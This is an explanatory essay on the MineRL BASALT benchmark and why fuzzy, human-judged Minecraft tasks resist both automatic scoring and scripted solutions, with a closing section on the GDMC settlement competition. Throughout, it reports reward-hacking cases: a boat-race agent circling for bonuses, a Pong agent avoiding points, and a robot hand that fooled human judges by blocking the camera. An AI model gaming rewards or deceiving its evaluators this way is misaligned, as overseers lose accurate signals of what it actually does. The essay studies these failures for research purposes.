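# Choosing Tasks Without Formal Success Criteria to Make Scripted Solutions Hard to Write

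## Human-feedback benchmarks and the problem of hand-written solutions

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare methods. Usually a program scores the results, for example by counting an agent's points in a game or checking whether a robot arm has reached a block. Some benchmarks instead use fuzzy tasks, which are described in ordinary language and whose success people can judge but no agreed program can test. MineRL BASALT (the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) has four such tasks in the video game Minecraft. One is to build a house in the style of a village, and another is to build a waterfall and then take a scenic picture of it. Its organisers, a group from universities and AI companies, ran BASALT as a competition in 2021 and 2022 and released it as a standing benchmark in 2023.

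BASALT's goals are deliberately vague because the benchmark exists to compare methods by which agents learn what people want, and a precise goal would let an entrant write a solution by hand instead. Determining whether a vague goal prevents this is harder than it looks and requires defining a few terms.

### Policies, rewards and scripts

An agent is a program that receives an observation from its environment at each step and responds with an action. Its policy is the rule, learned or written by hand, for choosing an action based on what it observes. In Minecraft, a policy might respond to a picture of a dark opening in a hillside with the action "hold down the forward key".

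In reinforcement learning, an agent learns its policy by trial and error, guided by a reward function. This is a program that scores the agent's behaviour, for example by giving one point for every log of wood collected, and training tries to maximise that score. A success predicate only checks whether the agent completed the task, for instance by testing whether its inventory holds a diamond.

Hand-written reward functions often fail to capture what their designers intended. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021), the proposal for the first BASALT competition, gives the example of an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent got a high score by circling endlessly to collect bonus items and never finished the race.

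One way to avoid this problem is to learn from human feedback, which means training an agent from human demonstrations, comparisons, labels or corrections instead of a written reward function. For example, someone might watch two clips of an agent in a village and say which looks more like building a pen. The simplest version is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the action a human demonstrator took in the same situation. The organisers gave entrants a cloned agent as a starting point, and on the waterfall task it learned to walk up to waterfalls but typically didn't make any. They guessed that this was because pouring water makes up a tiny fraction of the recorded actions, so a policy that predicts the usual action hardly ever predicts pouring.

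A scripted policy needs no feedback because a programmer writes its behaviour by hand for a particular task. For example, a script might make the agent walk forward, jump when a block is in the way, turn round at water, and stop after a minute.

### What a script does to a score

Hand engineering is any task-specific work by a programmer that replaces learning. Scripts are the most obvious kind, but reward functions written for the task and detectors built to spot caves also count. Suppose two teams get equal scores on a cave-finding task in Minecraft. One trained a learning algorithm on fifty recordings of human players, while the other had a programmer write a hundred lines of code based on what they knew about Minecraft caves. If the task changed to penning up two sheep, the first team could reuse its algorithm with fifty new recordings, but the second would need a new program based on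 knowledge of sheep. The second team's cave score measured its programmer's knowledge of caves, so it doesn't help a researcher who is using the leaderboard to choose a learning method.

Contests in reinforcement and imitation learning usually leave some way to place high without meaningfully following the organisers' intent, according to *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023), a retrospective of the second BASALT competition. One example is ObtainDiamond, an older Minecraft benchmark in which the agent has to mine a diamond and a program does the scoring. Many techniques were claimed to solve it, but *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023), the paper that released BASALT as a benchmark, reports that these successes often relied on one of three aids. Some developers gave the agent the full game state, which is the simulator's internal record of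 blocks, positions and items, rather than the picture on the screen. Others reworked the available actions so heavily that they built in human knowledge, or simplified how the game world behaves.

Hand-written solutions are acceptable as engineering, since someone who just wants a waterfall has no reason to care whether the agent learned to build it. In *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, the organisers (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) likewise count any method that solves the task as progress. But they expected that good performance would require human-feedback methods, because the alternatives would be too hard to write.

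### Why older environments were poor tests

Before BASALT, researchers typically tested human-feedback methods on environments designed for reinforcement learning. They hid the reward function from the learner, trained it on some kind of feedback, and then scored the result against the hidden reward. This test is sound only if an agent that has learned nothing about the goal scores badly, but such an agent often scores well.

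Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, without any reward from the environment. The agent's only reward was for surprise, measured as the error in its predictions. One network encodes each screen image x as a short list of numbers φ(x). A second network f predicts the next screen's list from the current screen and the chosen action a, and the reward is the squared error, ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖². An agent that maximises this reward seeks out whatever it can't yet predict. The curious agent collected more game points than a random player in 75% of the Atari games with one encoding method and in 70% with another.

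Breakout, where the player bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, shows why. The remaining pattern gets more complicated as the ball knocks out more bricks, so curiosity and the score rise together. Losing the last life resets the wall to a layout the agent has seen many times and is no longer curious about, so the agent also avoids dying. Burda and colleagues suspect that game designers are good at laying out a path that draws a player onward.

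Beating a random player takes little skill, and the curious agent did worse than random in a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey. The BASALT proposal by Shah and colleagues therefore slightly overstates the results when it says that such agents "tend to get high ground-truth reward" in Atari. Still, in some games the scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the real points, even though Burda and colleagues had made the task harder than usual by withholding the signal that an episode has ended. They note that when this signal is available, a reward of +1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough for a high score in Breakout.

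Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling, has the same weakness. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studies GAIL, an imitation method in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish an expert's moves from the agent's. The agent's reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate that a move came from the expert, so a higher estimate gives a higher reward. Kostrikov and colleagues froze an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every move, which made the reward −log(1 − 0.5) = log 2, about 0.69, on every step, whatever the agent did. Without any expert data, the agent still reached a score of around 1000 on Hopper, roughly a third of the expert's.

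A constant positive reward encourages the agent to stay upright, because a fall ends the episode and the agent stops collecting reward. Hopper's own scoring also includes a bonus for survival, so it favours the same behaviour. In his newsletter, Rohin Shah, who led the first BASALT competition, describes the resulting policy as one that stands still. The constant-reward agent even beat behavioural cloning, but the comparison was tilted in its favour because the experimenters had kept only every twentieth step of the expert recordings to make imitation harder. With complete recordings, cloning is competitive with GAIL.

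The same reward can teach an agent to delay when the task is to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give a simple example with a start state, a middle state and a goal, in which the expert goes straight through. Let a be the reward for the first move, b the reward for the move into the goal, and γ the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. The expert collects a + γb. An agent that steps back to the start once before finishing collects a + γ²a + γ³b, assuming the backward step earns nothing because no expert makes it. The expert earns more only if a is smaller than b(1 − γ²)/γ, which is about 2% of b at the usual γ = 0.99. A fully trained discriminator in this example sets a at about 63% of b, so an agent that maximises the reward will loop. On two simulated robot-arm tasks where speed mattered, an agent with this kind of reward failed completely to recover the expert's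 behaviour from 600 human demonstrations.

In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) tested algorithms for a built-in bias toward staying in an episode or ending it early. They built two toy environments in which the agent can either move back and forth between two states or leave. The environments differ only in the reward for each step, which is +1 in one and −1 in the other. Of three GAIL implementations, two matched the expert in the +1 environment but did worse than random in the −1 environment, where leaving early is best. The third succeeded in the −1 environment and failed in the +1 environment. On an ordinary benchmark with episodes of varying length, a researcher could easily mistake such a bias for skill at learning from people.

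All of these agents practised in the environment, so they could discover by accident that staying alive earns reward. An agent that never acts during training can't discover this by accident, so a fixed set of recordings might be safer. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) tested this possibility in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm receives a store of past attempts, each step labelled with its reward, and must produce a policy without making new attempts. Shin and colleagues took 17 tasks from D4RL, a widely used offline collection, and replaced every reward label with zero or with the average reward over the whole store, so that the labels carried no information about the goal.

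On 12 of the 17 tasks the loss was under 20%, by a measure that compares the true-reward score with the best score obtainable without it. With recordings of an expert on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, training on the true reward scored 467.8, compared with 493.1 for all zeros and 511.1 for the constant. Many offline algorithms behave much like behavioural cloning, and the one used here becomes identical to it when all rewards are zero, so copying is enough if the recordings show an expert. Reward labels mattered when the recordings were random or covered many different goals. In the larger of two maze tasks, for example, the score fell from 134.6 to 34.5 when every reward was zero. Each average comes from only three runs, so the small gaps mean little, but the maze gap is far too large to be noise. Shin and colleagues kept five tasks as suitable for testing reward learning.

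Shah also points out that researchers tune the settings of a human-feedback method using the true reward, which a user with a real problem wouldn't have, so published results may look better than they should.

Without a true reward, someone has to supply the judgements. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, simulates the human teachers, including various kinds of irrationality, on the grounds that real human input would make evaluation prohibitively slow. The BASALT proposal recommends a similar approach for practice runs on other Minecraft tasks that do have a reward function R. The simulated judge prefers attempt 1 to attempt 2 with probability exp(βR₁) / (exp(βR₁) + exp(βR₂)), where a larger β makes the judge more consistent. This formula can't be used on a task for which nobody can write R.

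### The four BASALT tasks

Shah gives two criteria for the BASALT tasks. Writing a reward function for them should be challenging, and the environment should allow many other goals that the agent could have been pursuing. Minecraft suits the second criterion because players dig up, carry and place blocks in a large open world with many different aims, so merely surviving or exploring gives little indication of which aim a task description refers to.

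The documentation for MineRL, the software package agents use to play the game, lists the later versions of the task wording, starting items and step limits. The time limits below are those step limits converted at the game's rate of 20 steps a second. The average lengths of human attempts come from Milani and colleagues' benchmark paper.

| Task | Start | Starting items | Time limit | Average human attempt |
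|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Plains | None | 3 minutes | 60 seconds |
| MakeWaterfall | Steep hills | 1 water bucket, 20 cobblestone, stone pickaxe, stone shovel | 5 minutes | 84 seconds |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Village | 64 fences, 64 fence gates, 1 carrot, 1 wheat, 1 wheat seeds | 5 minutes | 119 seconds |
| BuildVillageHouse | Village | Stone pickaxe, stone axe, 64 each of 28 materials | 12 minutes | 391 seconds |

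In FindCave, which has the shortest description, the agent must explore until it finds a cave and end the episode once inside. It may not dig down from the surface. For MakeWaterfall, the agent must "make a beautiful waterfall" and then take an "aesthetic" picture of it. Minecraft has no camera, so the agent moves to a good spot, faces the waterfall and ends the episode, and the last view counts as the picture. In the 2021 version the agent carried two water buckets and a snowball, and threw the snowball to take the picture.

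CreateVillageAnimalPen has more explicit requirements. The pen must stand next to a village house, hold at least two animals, all of one kind (chickens, cows, pigs or sheep), and have at least one gate that lets players in and out easily. The agent may kill strays of the wrong kind, but it must not harm villagers or existing buildings. The carrot, wheat and seeds are for luring the animals.

In BuildVillageHouse, the agent is instructed to build a house "in the style of the village without damaging the village", in an appropriate location, and then give a brief tour by turning slowly to show the walls and roof. Village styles vary with the surrounding terrain, so the agent carries many materials, including packed ice and cobwebs. The organisers also told the people who recorded demonstrations that they needn't copy an existing house exactly, and that slight deviations that kept the style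 were more interesting.

Those demonstrations are the main training material. For the 2022 competition, 20 contractors, paid 20 dollars an hour, and a few of the organisers played the four tasks. They produced 13,928 videos totalling 361 hours, with keyboard and mouse actions recorded for every frame. Milani and colleagues count 95% of the attempts as successes, but they define a success as an attempt that the player chose to end, as opposed to dying or running out of time, so even an ugly waterfall can count. Entrants could ignore the recordings and gather other kinds of feedback, as long as a contractor who knows Minecraft could give it after at most half an hour of instruction.

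Human judges watch pairs of agents attempt the same task and say which did better. The organisers turn these comparisons into scores, where a score near 0 is average among the agents evaluated.

### Any method, except reading the game state

Shah and colleagues called their approach "no-holds-barred". Entrants could use any technique, including hand-written rewards and scripts, whereas a sister competition on mining diamonds restricted methods to keep such knowledge out. The organisers argued that people building AI systems in the real world face no such restrictions. They hoped to favour general techniques over hard-coding for one task by requiring an agent for each of the four tasks and counting all four towards the final score. This did not guarantee general techniques, since the training code could differ from task to task. The relaxed rules also saved work, and Shah and colleagues report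 in their retrospective that entrants asked barely any questions about what was allowed.

The rules still limited computing time and hours of live human feedback, and required entrants to publish their code. The only real restriction on method was that entrants could not extract information from the Minecraft simulator beyond what the organisers provided, either during training or in the finished agent. For instance, an entrant could not read from the game whether the agent was in a village and use that as a training reward, even if the final agent would work from the screen alone. To enforce this, the organisers inspected the top entrants' training code and reran it to check whether it produced a similar agent. Milani and colleagues set a slightly looser rule for the 2023 benchmark, where developers may look at other information while building the agent, but the agent itself must act on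 the pixels.

The organisers make the exception because real applications usually have no perfect simulator to read. A household robot, for example, has no list of the kitchen's contents to look up.

The ban also means that the goals may not have had to be vague. Since entrants couldn't access the game state, the organisers could have used a private program to read it and mark the attempts automatically. When a newsletter reader suggested that some automated evaluation might be reasonable, Shah replied that the organisers had considered tasks that could be marked this way, but hadn't come up with any they liked as much.

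## Why a vague goal makes a success test hard to write

To mark BASALT automatically, the organisers would have needed a success predicate for each task. A developer can also use such a predicate as a basic reward function, giving the agent 1 when it returns yes and 0 when it returns no. Shah therefore infers that a task whose reward is hard to write is also hard to mark automatically. Shah and colleagues' proposal calls human judging an "unavoidable evil", since any other metric would probably need some kind of formal specification. In AIcrowd's *Problem Statements*, the official page for the 2021 competition, the organisers add that people often struggle to design a reward even for a task they can describe in words.

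How hard a success test is to write depends partly on whether the program can read the game state or only the pixels. The organisers could have written a test that reads the game state, but an entrant's program had to work from pixels alone.

### A predicate for the village house

The goal of BuildVillageHouse splits into six conditions. There must be a house, it must be new, it must match the village's style, and it must stand in a suitable place. The agent must also leave the village unharmed and finish with a tour that shows every wall.

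A programmer with access to the game state could check for a house by looking for an air pocket enclosed by a floor, walls and a roof, with a door. A hollow dirt cube with a door would pass this test, while a well-built cottage missing one roof block would fail because the air inside would connect to the air outside. The programmer could allow small gaps, but then some ruins would pass. A programmer with access only to pixels could train a detector on pictures of houses, but it would detect one almost immediately because the agent starts in a village full of them.

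Newness is the easiest condition to check from the game state. The program stores a copy of the village at the start and compares it with the village at the end. The main unclear case is an extension to an old house, which is new construction but arguably not a new house. A program that has access only to the screen would need a record of which houses were already there, including any the agent hadn't yet looked at.

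A program could score style by the share of the new house's blocks that also appear in the village's existing houses, but a windowless cube made of the right planks would score 100%. The organisers evidently didn't think that the right blocks guaranteed the right style, because the 2022 judging form, which Milani and colleagues reproduce in their benchmark paper, asks about the two separately. It also asks which house looks better. A stricter program could compare the new house's shape with those of its neighbours. However, the organisers preferred slight deviations to exact copies, so the program would need both a minimum and a maximum similarity, and the task description gives neither.

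The instructions give only one example of "an appropriate location", next to the path through the village. A program could measure the distance from the door to the nearest path block. That test would reject a good site beside a pond and accept a house on the path's edge that blocked a neighbour's door.

The instructions give more examples of harm: taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. The game state records all of these. But the instructions also let players reshape the ground to make room for the house, so a program can't count every changed block as damage and has to tell a farm plot from spare land. A program that saw only the agent's screen would miss anything that happened behind the agent, such as a cow wandering out through a gate the agent had left open. An agent that does nothing fully meets the requirement to do no harm, so Milani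 and colleagues expect an agent that acts at random to score poorly on every question except the one about harm.

A program could use the agent's position and camera angle to work out which walls came into view during the tour and for how long, but the programmer would still have to decide what counts as a success. The instructions are to spin around slowly so that all the walls and the roof are visible. A player can do this by turning on the spot inside the building, which shows only the inner walls, or by walking around the building to show the outer walls. The programmer has to choose between these readings or accept both, and also has to set a speed limit for "slowly".

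### The other three tasks

The judging form gives a rough idea of how vague each task is. Some questions are direct, such as whether a player created a waterfall, and the judge answers them separately for each player. Others are comparative, such as which player chose the better location. The counts below exclude the final question about which player was better overall.

| Task | Direct questions | Comparative questions |
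|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 1 (found and entered a cave) | 7, mostly about speed, searching and noticing caves |
| MakeWaterfall | 2 (made a waterfall, ended the video facing it) | 4, including location and picture |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 6 (harm, enclosure, number of animals, type of animals, gate, nearness to a house) | 4, including location and skill at penning |
| BuildVillageHouse | 1 (harmed the village) | 7, including style, materials and looks |

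The form has no direct question about whether a player built a house. Judges only had to say whose structure seemed most like one.

CreateVillageAnimalPen takes people longer than making a waterfall, but its goal is easier to put into code. A program with access to the game state can check that the fence has no gaps, count the animals inside and look for a gate. The rules are still slightly ambiguous, because the people who recorded demonstrations could also pen rabbits, which the task description for agents leaves out. A programmer would have to decide whether rabbits count, though a judge might not care.

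For MakeWaterfall, a program with access to the game state could check that water from the agent's bucket falls at least five blocks and that some of it is visible in the final view. It would also have to test whether the waterfall is "beautiful" and the picture "scenic". A programmer could require a minimum height, water near the centre of the image or some visible sky, but each rule would accept some dull pictures and reject some good ones. A model trained to judge images or video might do better, but it would be a learned judge rather than a written test. With only pixels, even checking that the agent made the waterfall is difficult, because Minecraft's hills contain natural waterfalls that look much like the agent's own.

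FindCave's goal is almost precise enough for a program to test. Minecraft tracks how much daylight reaches each position, so a program could check that the agent ends in a dark, naturally formed hollow and did not dig in from the surface. The organisers could settle borderline cases, such as the mouth of a cave or a deep ravine open to the sky, with another sentence in the rules.

Recognising a cave from pixels is much harder. The agent that won the 2022 competition was reasonably good at searching for and reaching areas likely to contain caves, but it struggled to find the caves themselves. Milani and colleagues suggest that its cave detector may have been the bottleneck. So a reward for FindCave is hard to write mostly because of the ban on reading the game state. For the house, some of the difficulty would remain without the ban.

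### Combining imperfect detectors

Suppose an entrant trains a separate detector for each of the six house conditions, and each detector is right on 90% of attempts. If their errors are independent, all six are right on 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of attempts. A house that meets every condition would therefore fail the combined test about 47% of the time. For all six to be right on 90% of attempts, each would have to be right on about 98.3%.

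Real detectors might not err independently. If they all erred on the same attempts, all six would be right 90% of the time. If no two ever erred on the same attempt, the figure would fall to 40%.

The combined test is much less likely to accept a bad house. Suppose a house meets five of the six conditions but is in the wrong style. It passes only if the style detector is wrong and the other five detectors are right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9%. If the organisers used the test once to mark a finished agent, this error rate might be tolerable.

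In training, however, the agent makes many attempts. If it builds 50 such houses and the detector's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.059)⁵⁰, or about 95%. Training then reinforces whatever the agent did on that attempt. A detector's errors also tend to repeat. If it wrongly classifies a row of planks as a finished wall from one angle, it will probably do so again, and the agent can learn to stand at that angle. A detector's accuracy on recordings of human players therefore poorly predicts its accuracy on attempts that training has selected because they pass.

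Shah and colleagues trace this problem to training that treats the reward function as the sole definition of what the agent should do in every possible situation, even though the designer may have thought about only a few. They would prefer to treat a written reward as possibly flawed or incomplete evidence of what the designer wants.

A reward learned from people has the same weakness if the people stop giving feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which of two short clips a judge would prefer, and used its output as the agent's reward. Normally they collected new comparisons as the agent improved. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

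Fresh human feedback doesn't fully solve the problem, because people can also misjudge what they see on a screen. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same work, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

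### Clicks, key presses and time

Between rounds of human judging, BASALT researchers need a way to tell whether training is going well. Milani and colleagues looked for proxies, quantities that a program can easily measure and that tend to go along with success. They counted right mouse clicks as a proxy for blocks placed, and steps with a movement key held down as a proxy for distance travelled. They also used the length of an attempt as a sign of how hard the task is and whether the agent is behaving normally.

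In the human recordings, players made around 180 right clicks per attempt when building a house, compared with 20 to 40 for a waterfall or an animal pen. Figures like these help identify failures. An agent that places no blocks almost certainly hasn't built a house, and one that never moves is unlikely to find a cave. An agent that takes far more or less time than people do may also be behaving worse, although Milani and colleagues say that taking a normal amount of time is "clearly not definitive" evidence of success.

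They warn researchers not to train agents directly on these numbers, because agents can easily exploit them. An agent could, for example, match the human average by right-clicking 180 times at the sky, or cover a lot of distance by running in circles. Passing these checks is close to necessary for success but far from sufficient, so researchers can use them to spot a broken agent.

### Waterfalls in the wrong place

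Even a perfect yes-or-no test can miss much of what the judges care about. GoUp, the team that won in 2022, combined scripts with trained image detectors. Its agent made waterfalls at a rate closer to that of human players, but Milani and colleagues found that it struggled on all the other waterfall questions, including those about choosing a good location and taking a good picture. They point out that simply checking whether the agent had created a waterfall would miss these weaknesses.

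The overall comparisons partly reflected these flaws. In the competition's retrospective by Milani and colleagues, GoUp scored 1.21 on MakeWaterfall, while the two human experts scored 1.94 and 2.42. Despite its poor photography, GoUp still finished well ahead of the next best entrant, which scored 0.43. The vague part of the goal kept GoUp's partly scripted agent below human level, but the agent still beat its rivals, few of which were close to making a beautiful waterfall either.

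### Shah's argument for allowing written rewards

Many people who work on AI safety claim that reward functions are hard to specify. In a discussion of the first competition, Shah argued that anyone who believes this should be able to create tasks on which people fail even when they are free to write a reward. He described BASALT as an attempt to do that. On this view, allowing written rewards is part of the experiment, since a ban would have prevented the organisers from finding out whether such rewards worked.

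The organisers also tried to test the idea before the competition by spending some time thinking about how they would solve possible tasks with hand-written rewards or rules of thumb. They eliminated a couple of tasks as a result. Shah still allowed that writing a reward was possible, and that an entrant who put in a very large amount of time might succeed.

One reader objected that specifying a reward for a particular task is very different from specifying the goals of a general AI system. The reader added that a reward function might work 99.9% of the time and still be dangerous, because a system could exploit the remaining cases. Shah replied that he wanted to defend the claim about particular tasks, whatever the wider field believed. He also said that if he thought developers could build a separate system for any task, and that only very general systems were dangerous, he would push hard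 for building only task-specific systems.

The reader's distinction limits what BASALT can show. If entrants wrote a good reward for a village house, it wouldn't follow that anyone could write one for a general assistant, which has to deal with many situations its designers never considered. Failure would be more informative, because a general assistant would also have to handle requests as ordinary as building a house in a certain style. But with only a few months and a small budget, entrants might also fail because they ran out of time or couldn't extract what they needed from the pixels.

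### The backflip comparison

An earlier experiment, by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, compared a written reward with human judgement more directly. They taught Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips. A person watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The researchers then looked for the reward that best explained these choices, using in reverse essentially the same formula that the BASALT organisers later suggested for simulated judges. After 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, Hopper could repeatedly flip and land upright.

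The researchers claimed in the preprint of the same paper (2017) that it was "unclear how to hand-engineer a reward function" for behaviours like this. But the OpenAI post, which shares two authors with the paper, reports that the team did write one for the backflip, and that it took them two hours. The reward at each step is

backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × effort + 0.05 × backslide).

Here backroll is how fast the robot's body rotates backwards, height is how high its body is, and backslide is how fast it moves backwards. Effort measures how hard the motors drive the joints. The formula mainly rewards backward rotation, and gives more credit when the robot is high up and pushing hard. It has no explicit term for completing a turn or landing upright.

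The written reward did produce a backflip, although the researchers considered it "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from human feedback. This supports a weaker claim than the one in the preprint, namely that someone could write a reward for the backflip, but doing so took longer than giving feedback and produced a less elegant result. The evidence for even this claim is limited, because the researchers gave the feedback themselves and the post reports no independent judges of elegance. The hour of feedback also leaves out the work of building the learning system, although a researcher could reuse that system for other tasks.

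The backflip also shows that a success test can be easier to write than a useful reward. A programmer with access to Hopper's exact movements could check fairly easily whether it had made a full backward turn and landed on its foot. But a robot that starts by moving at random might never complete a flip, so it would never receive a reward to learn from. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) point out in *PEBBLE* that such sparse rewards are easy to provide but often aren't enough to train an agent. The two-hour reward gives the robot partial credit for moving in the right direction, which a yes-or-no test can't do.

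Christiano and colleagues also trained Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, on the judgements of people who were asked to prefer clips in which it was "standing upright". The standard reward already included a similar bonus, but training on the human judgements worked significantly better than training on simulated judgements based on that reward. The researchers thought the instruction was the likely reason. The result comes from a single run with human feedback, so it is suggestive at best.

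Lee, Smith and Abbeel later taught Hopper to backflip with only 50 comparisons. They also trained Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, on its benchmark's hand-written reward, and it achieved the maximum score while walking on one leg. As with GoUp's waterfalls, the agent met the written criterion but not in the way people wanted. With 200 human comparisons, the researchers got it to walk more naturally on both legs.

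The written rewards in these experiments could use exact measurements that the simulator supplied at every step. Hopper's reward, for example, could use the height of the robot's body and the speed of each joint. BASALT entrants had no such measurements, so an entrant who wanted to reward a tall waterfall would first have had to work out from the picture where the water was and how far it fell.

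## Why a vague goal does not by itself rule out a script

Entrants could avoid measuring success by scripting the agent's behaviour. A scripted policy doesn't have to calculate how tall or beautiful its waterfall is, because the programmer has already decided what the agent will do and the judges decide whether they like the result.

### One acceptable outcome is enough

A success predicate has to give the right answer for every outcome an agent could bring about on a given map, while a script only has to bring about one outcome that judges would accept. The script's author can therefore choose a small group of outcomes that are easy to reach and that judges would clearly accept, and ignore the rest.

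For MakeWaterfall, B might contain the outcomes in which water falls at least ten blocks down a cliff and the final view shows the whole waterfall. Judges may disagree about whether a three-block trickle behind a tree is beautiful. Someone writing a predicate has to decide whether that trickle counts, but someone writing a script can avoid producing one.

A vague goal can make the script easier to write, because many outcomes pass. Suppose the instructions required a waterfall exactly twelve blocks high that faces north, and only one ledge in forty was suitable. The agent would have to inspect and measure forty ledges on average. If judges would accept a waterfall from half the ledges, the average would fall to two.

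The difference between a script and a written reward is less sharp. A developer could write a reward that counts only outcomes in B, even though other waterfalls are also good. An agent could learn from this reward, although it would be useless for judging a competition because it would fail entrants with different taste. But training would also teach the agent to exploit any mistakes in the reward, whereas a script follows the route its author chose, even if it often fails.

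However, BASALT has no pass mark, so a script that always makes the same plain waterfall will lose to an agent that chooses its location more carefully. The vague part of the goal therefore affects the script's ranking, even if it doesn't stop the script from working.

### A script for the waterfall

The agent's single bucket of water is enough for a large waterfall under Minecraft's physics, as Shah and colleagues point out. A programmer who wanted to avoid machine learning might write these steps:

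| Step | What the agent does | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Climb | Holds the forward and jump keys, and turns when the picture stops changing | Mostly trivial |
| 2. Find an edge | Stops where the ground drops several blocks | Needs perception |
| 3. Pour | Selects the bucket, looks down at the edge and presses the use button | Trivial at a good edge |
| 4. Back away | Moves to a place with a clear view of the falling water | Needs perception |
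| 5. Turn | Faces the waterfall | Trivial after a straight walk, otherwise needs perception |
| 6. End | Ends the episode | Trivial |

Finding the edge is hard because the agent sees a flat image. A cliff and a gentle slope of the same grass can look alike, and a script that confuses them will make a puddle instead of a waterfall. Backing away is also hard, because if the agent pours from the top of a cliff and walks straight back, the water runs down the far side, out of its view. To see the water, the agent has to climb down or cross to another ledge, over ground the programmer has never seen.

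A cruder script wouldn't need a cliff. The agent could build a tall pillar under itself by repeatedly jumping and placing a cobblestone block beneath its feet. It could then empty the bucket, sink to the ground inside the falling water, walk away in a straight line and turn round. This would work on any fairly open patch of ground with almost no visual input. But water running down a stone post would probably win few comparisons for beauty, so a programmer who wanted a high score would have to make the script look for cliffs. In this case the vague goal makes scripting harder indirectly, by giving the programmer a reason to attempt the parts that need perception.

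### What makes a task hard to script

Varied terrain is the most basic obstacle to a script. Shah and colleagues planned to test agents in worlds generated like the training worlds but from different random seeds. With a single known map, an entrant could have recorded a skilled player's key presses and more or less replayed them. On a new map, the agent has to respond to its surroundings using only the pixels it receives.

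Long tasks give a script more chances to go wrong. A script might need 180 right clicks to build a village house, about as many as people use. If each click had an independent 99% chance of doing what the programmer intended, all 180 would succeed only about 16% of the time (0.99¹⁸⁰). At 99.9% per click, the figure rises to about 84%. A script could repair its mistakes, but first it would have to detect from the picture that a block was missing.

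Animals add a different problem because they move. For CreateVillageAnimalPen, a script has to find two animals of the same kind, hold out the right food, lead them through the gate and shut it before they wander out. No fixed list of key presses can do this reliably, even though the goal is less vague than making a beautiful waterfall.

All of these difficulties would remain even if the goal were precise, so how hard a goal is to define and how hard a task is to script can vary independently. The following table gives a Minecraft task for each combination, assuming the agent has to act from what is on the screen.

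| | Easier to script | Harder to script |
|---|---|---|
| **Crisp goal** | TreeChop: collect wood in a forest | ObtainDiamond: mine a diamond, starting with nothing |
| **Vague goal** | MakeWaterfall: make a beautiful waterfall and take a picture | BuildVillageHouse: build a house in the village's style |

In TreeChop, a MineRL task with a programmed reward, an agent that walks forward while holding the attack button will eventually run into a tree and cut some wood. A program can check success in ObtainDiamond just as easily, but the agent has to make a series of wooden, stone and iron tools and then find diamonds deep underground. MakeWaterfall is "easier" only in comparison with the village house, which takes far more actions, so more can go wrong.

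### The settlement competition

Generative Design in Minecraft (GDMC) is a competition, first held in 2018, for programs that build a settlement on an unfamiliar map. Shah and colleagues mentioned it in the BASALT proposal but didn't consider it particularly relevant to learning from human feedback. It is useful here because its goal is at least as vague as BASALT's and its rules remove most of the other obstacles to scripting.

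In the Generative Design in Minecraft competition, human judges give each entry 0 to 10 points for adaptability to the map, functionality, evocative narrative and visual aesthetics. *Generative Design in Minecraft (GDMC)* (Salge, Canaan and colleagues, 2018) lists guiding questions for the judges, such as whether a player can walk everywhere, whether the settlement evokes an interesting story and whether it looks good. According to *The AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft* (2021), a report on the first year, the organisers repeatedly stressed that these questions were only examples and that they would rely on the judges' own interpretation. A score of 5 means that a judge wouldn't be surprised if a human had built the settlement.

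Salge, Aranha and colleagues (2021) explain in *Impressions of the GDMC AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft* that the organisers deliberately left out a computable measure of quality because they worried that competitors would score well on it with settlements that people found unsatisfying. But human judging by vague criteria would not by itself have ruled out even a crude script that pastes one hand-designed settlement onto every map. Partly to prevent this, the organisers required programs to work on unseen maps with varied terrain.

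GDMC competitors' programs can read the block at any coordinates and replace it, and the original rules set no limit on materials. A GDMC guide to submission methods includes sample code that builds a solid block of oak planks with a single command. A BASALT agent would have to place each plank by moving, aiming and clicking.

#### The generator that won in 2022

*Believable Minecraft Settlements by Means of Decentralised Iterative Planning* (Van der Staaij, Prins and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 winning program, which five people developed. The program first turns the map into grids that record features such as height, slope and water. It then plans a short piece of road on the flattest spot. After that, it typically runs 60 rounds of planning, in which dozens of small hand-written routines take turns trying to add a road, a farm, a tree or some other structure.

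Each routine finds the places that meet its constraints, scores a random sample of them and chooses the best. The watchtower routine, for example, gives better scores to high ground that is far from other watchtowers. The church routine can remove other planned buildings to make room, because the designers considered a church an important part of a city. When the plan is complete, the program places the blocks, assembling the church from prefabricated pieces and varying its shape. It invents names for the streets and residents using a simple statistical model of letter sequences in Dutch names, which is the closest thing to learning that van der Staaij and colleagues describe.

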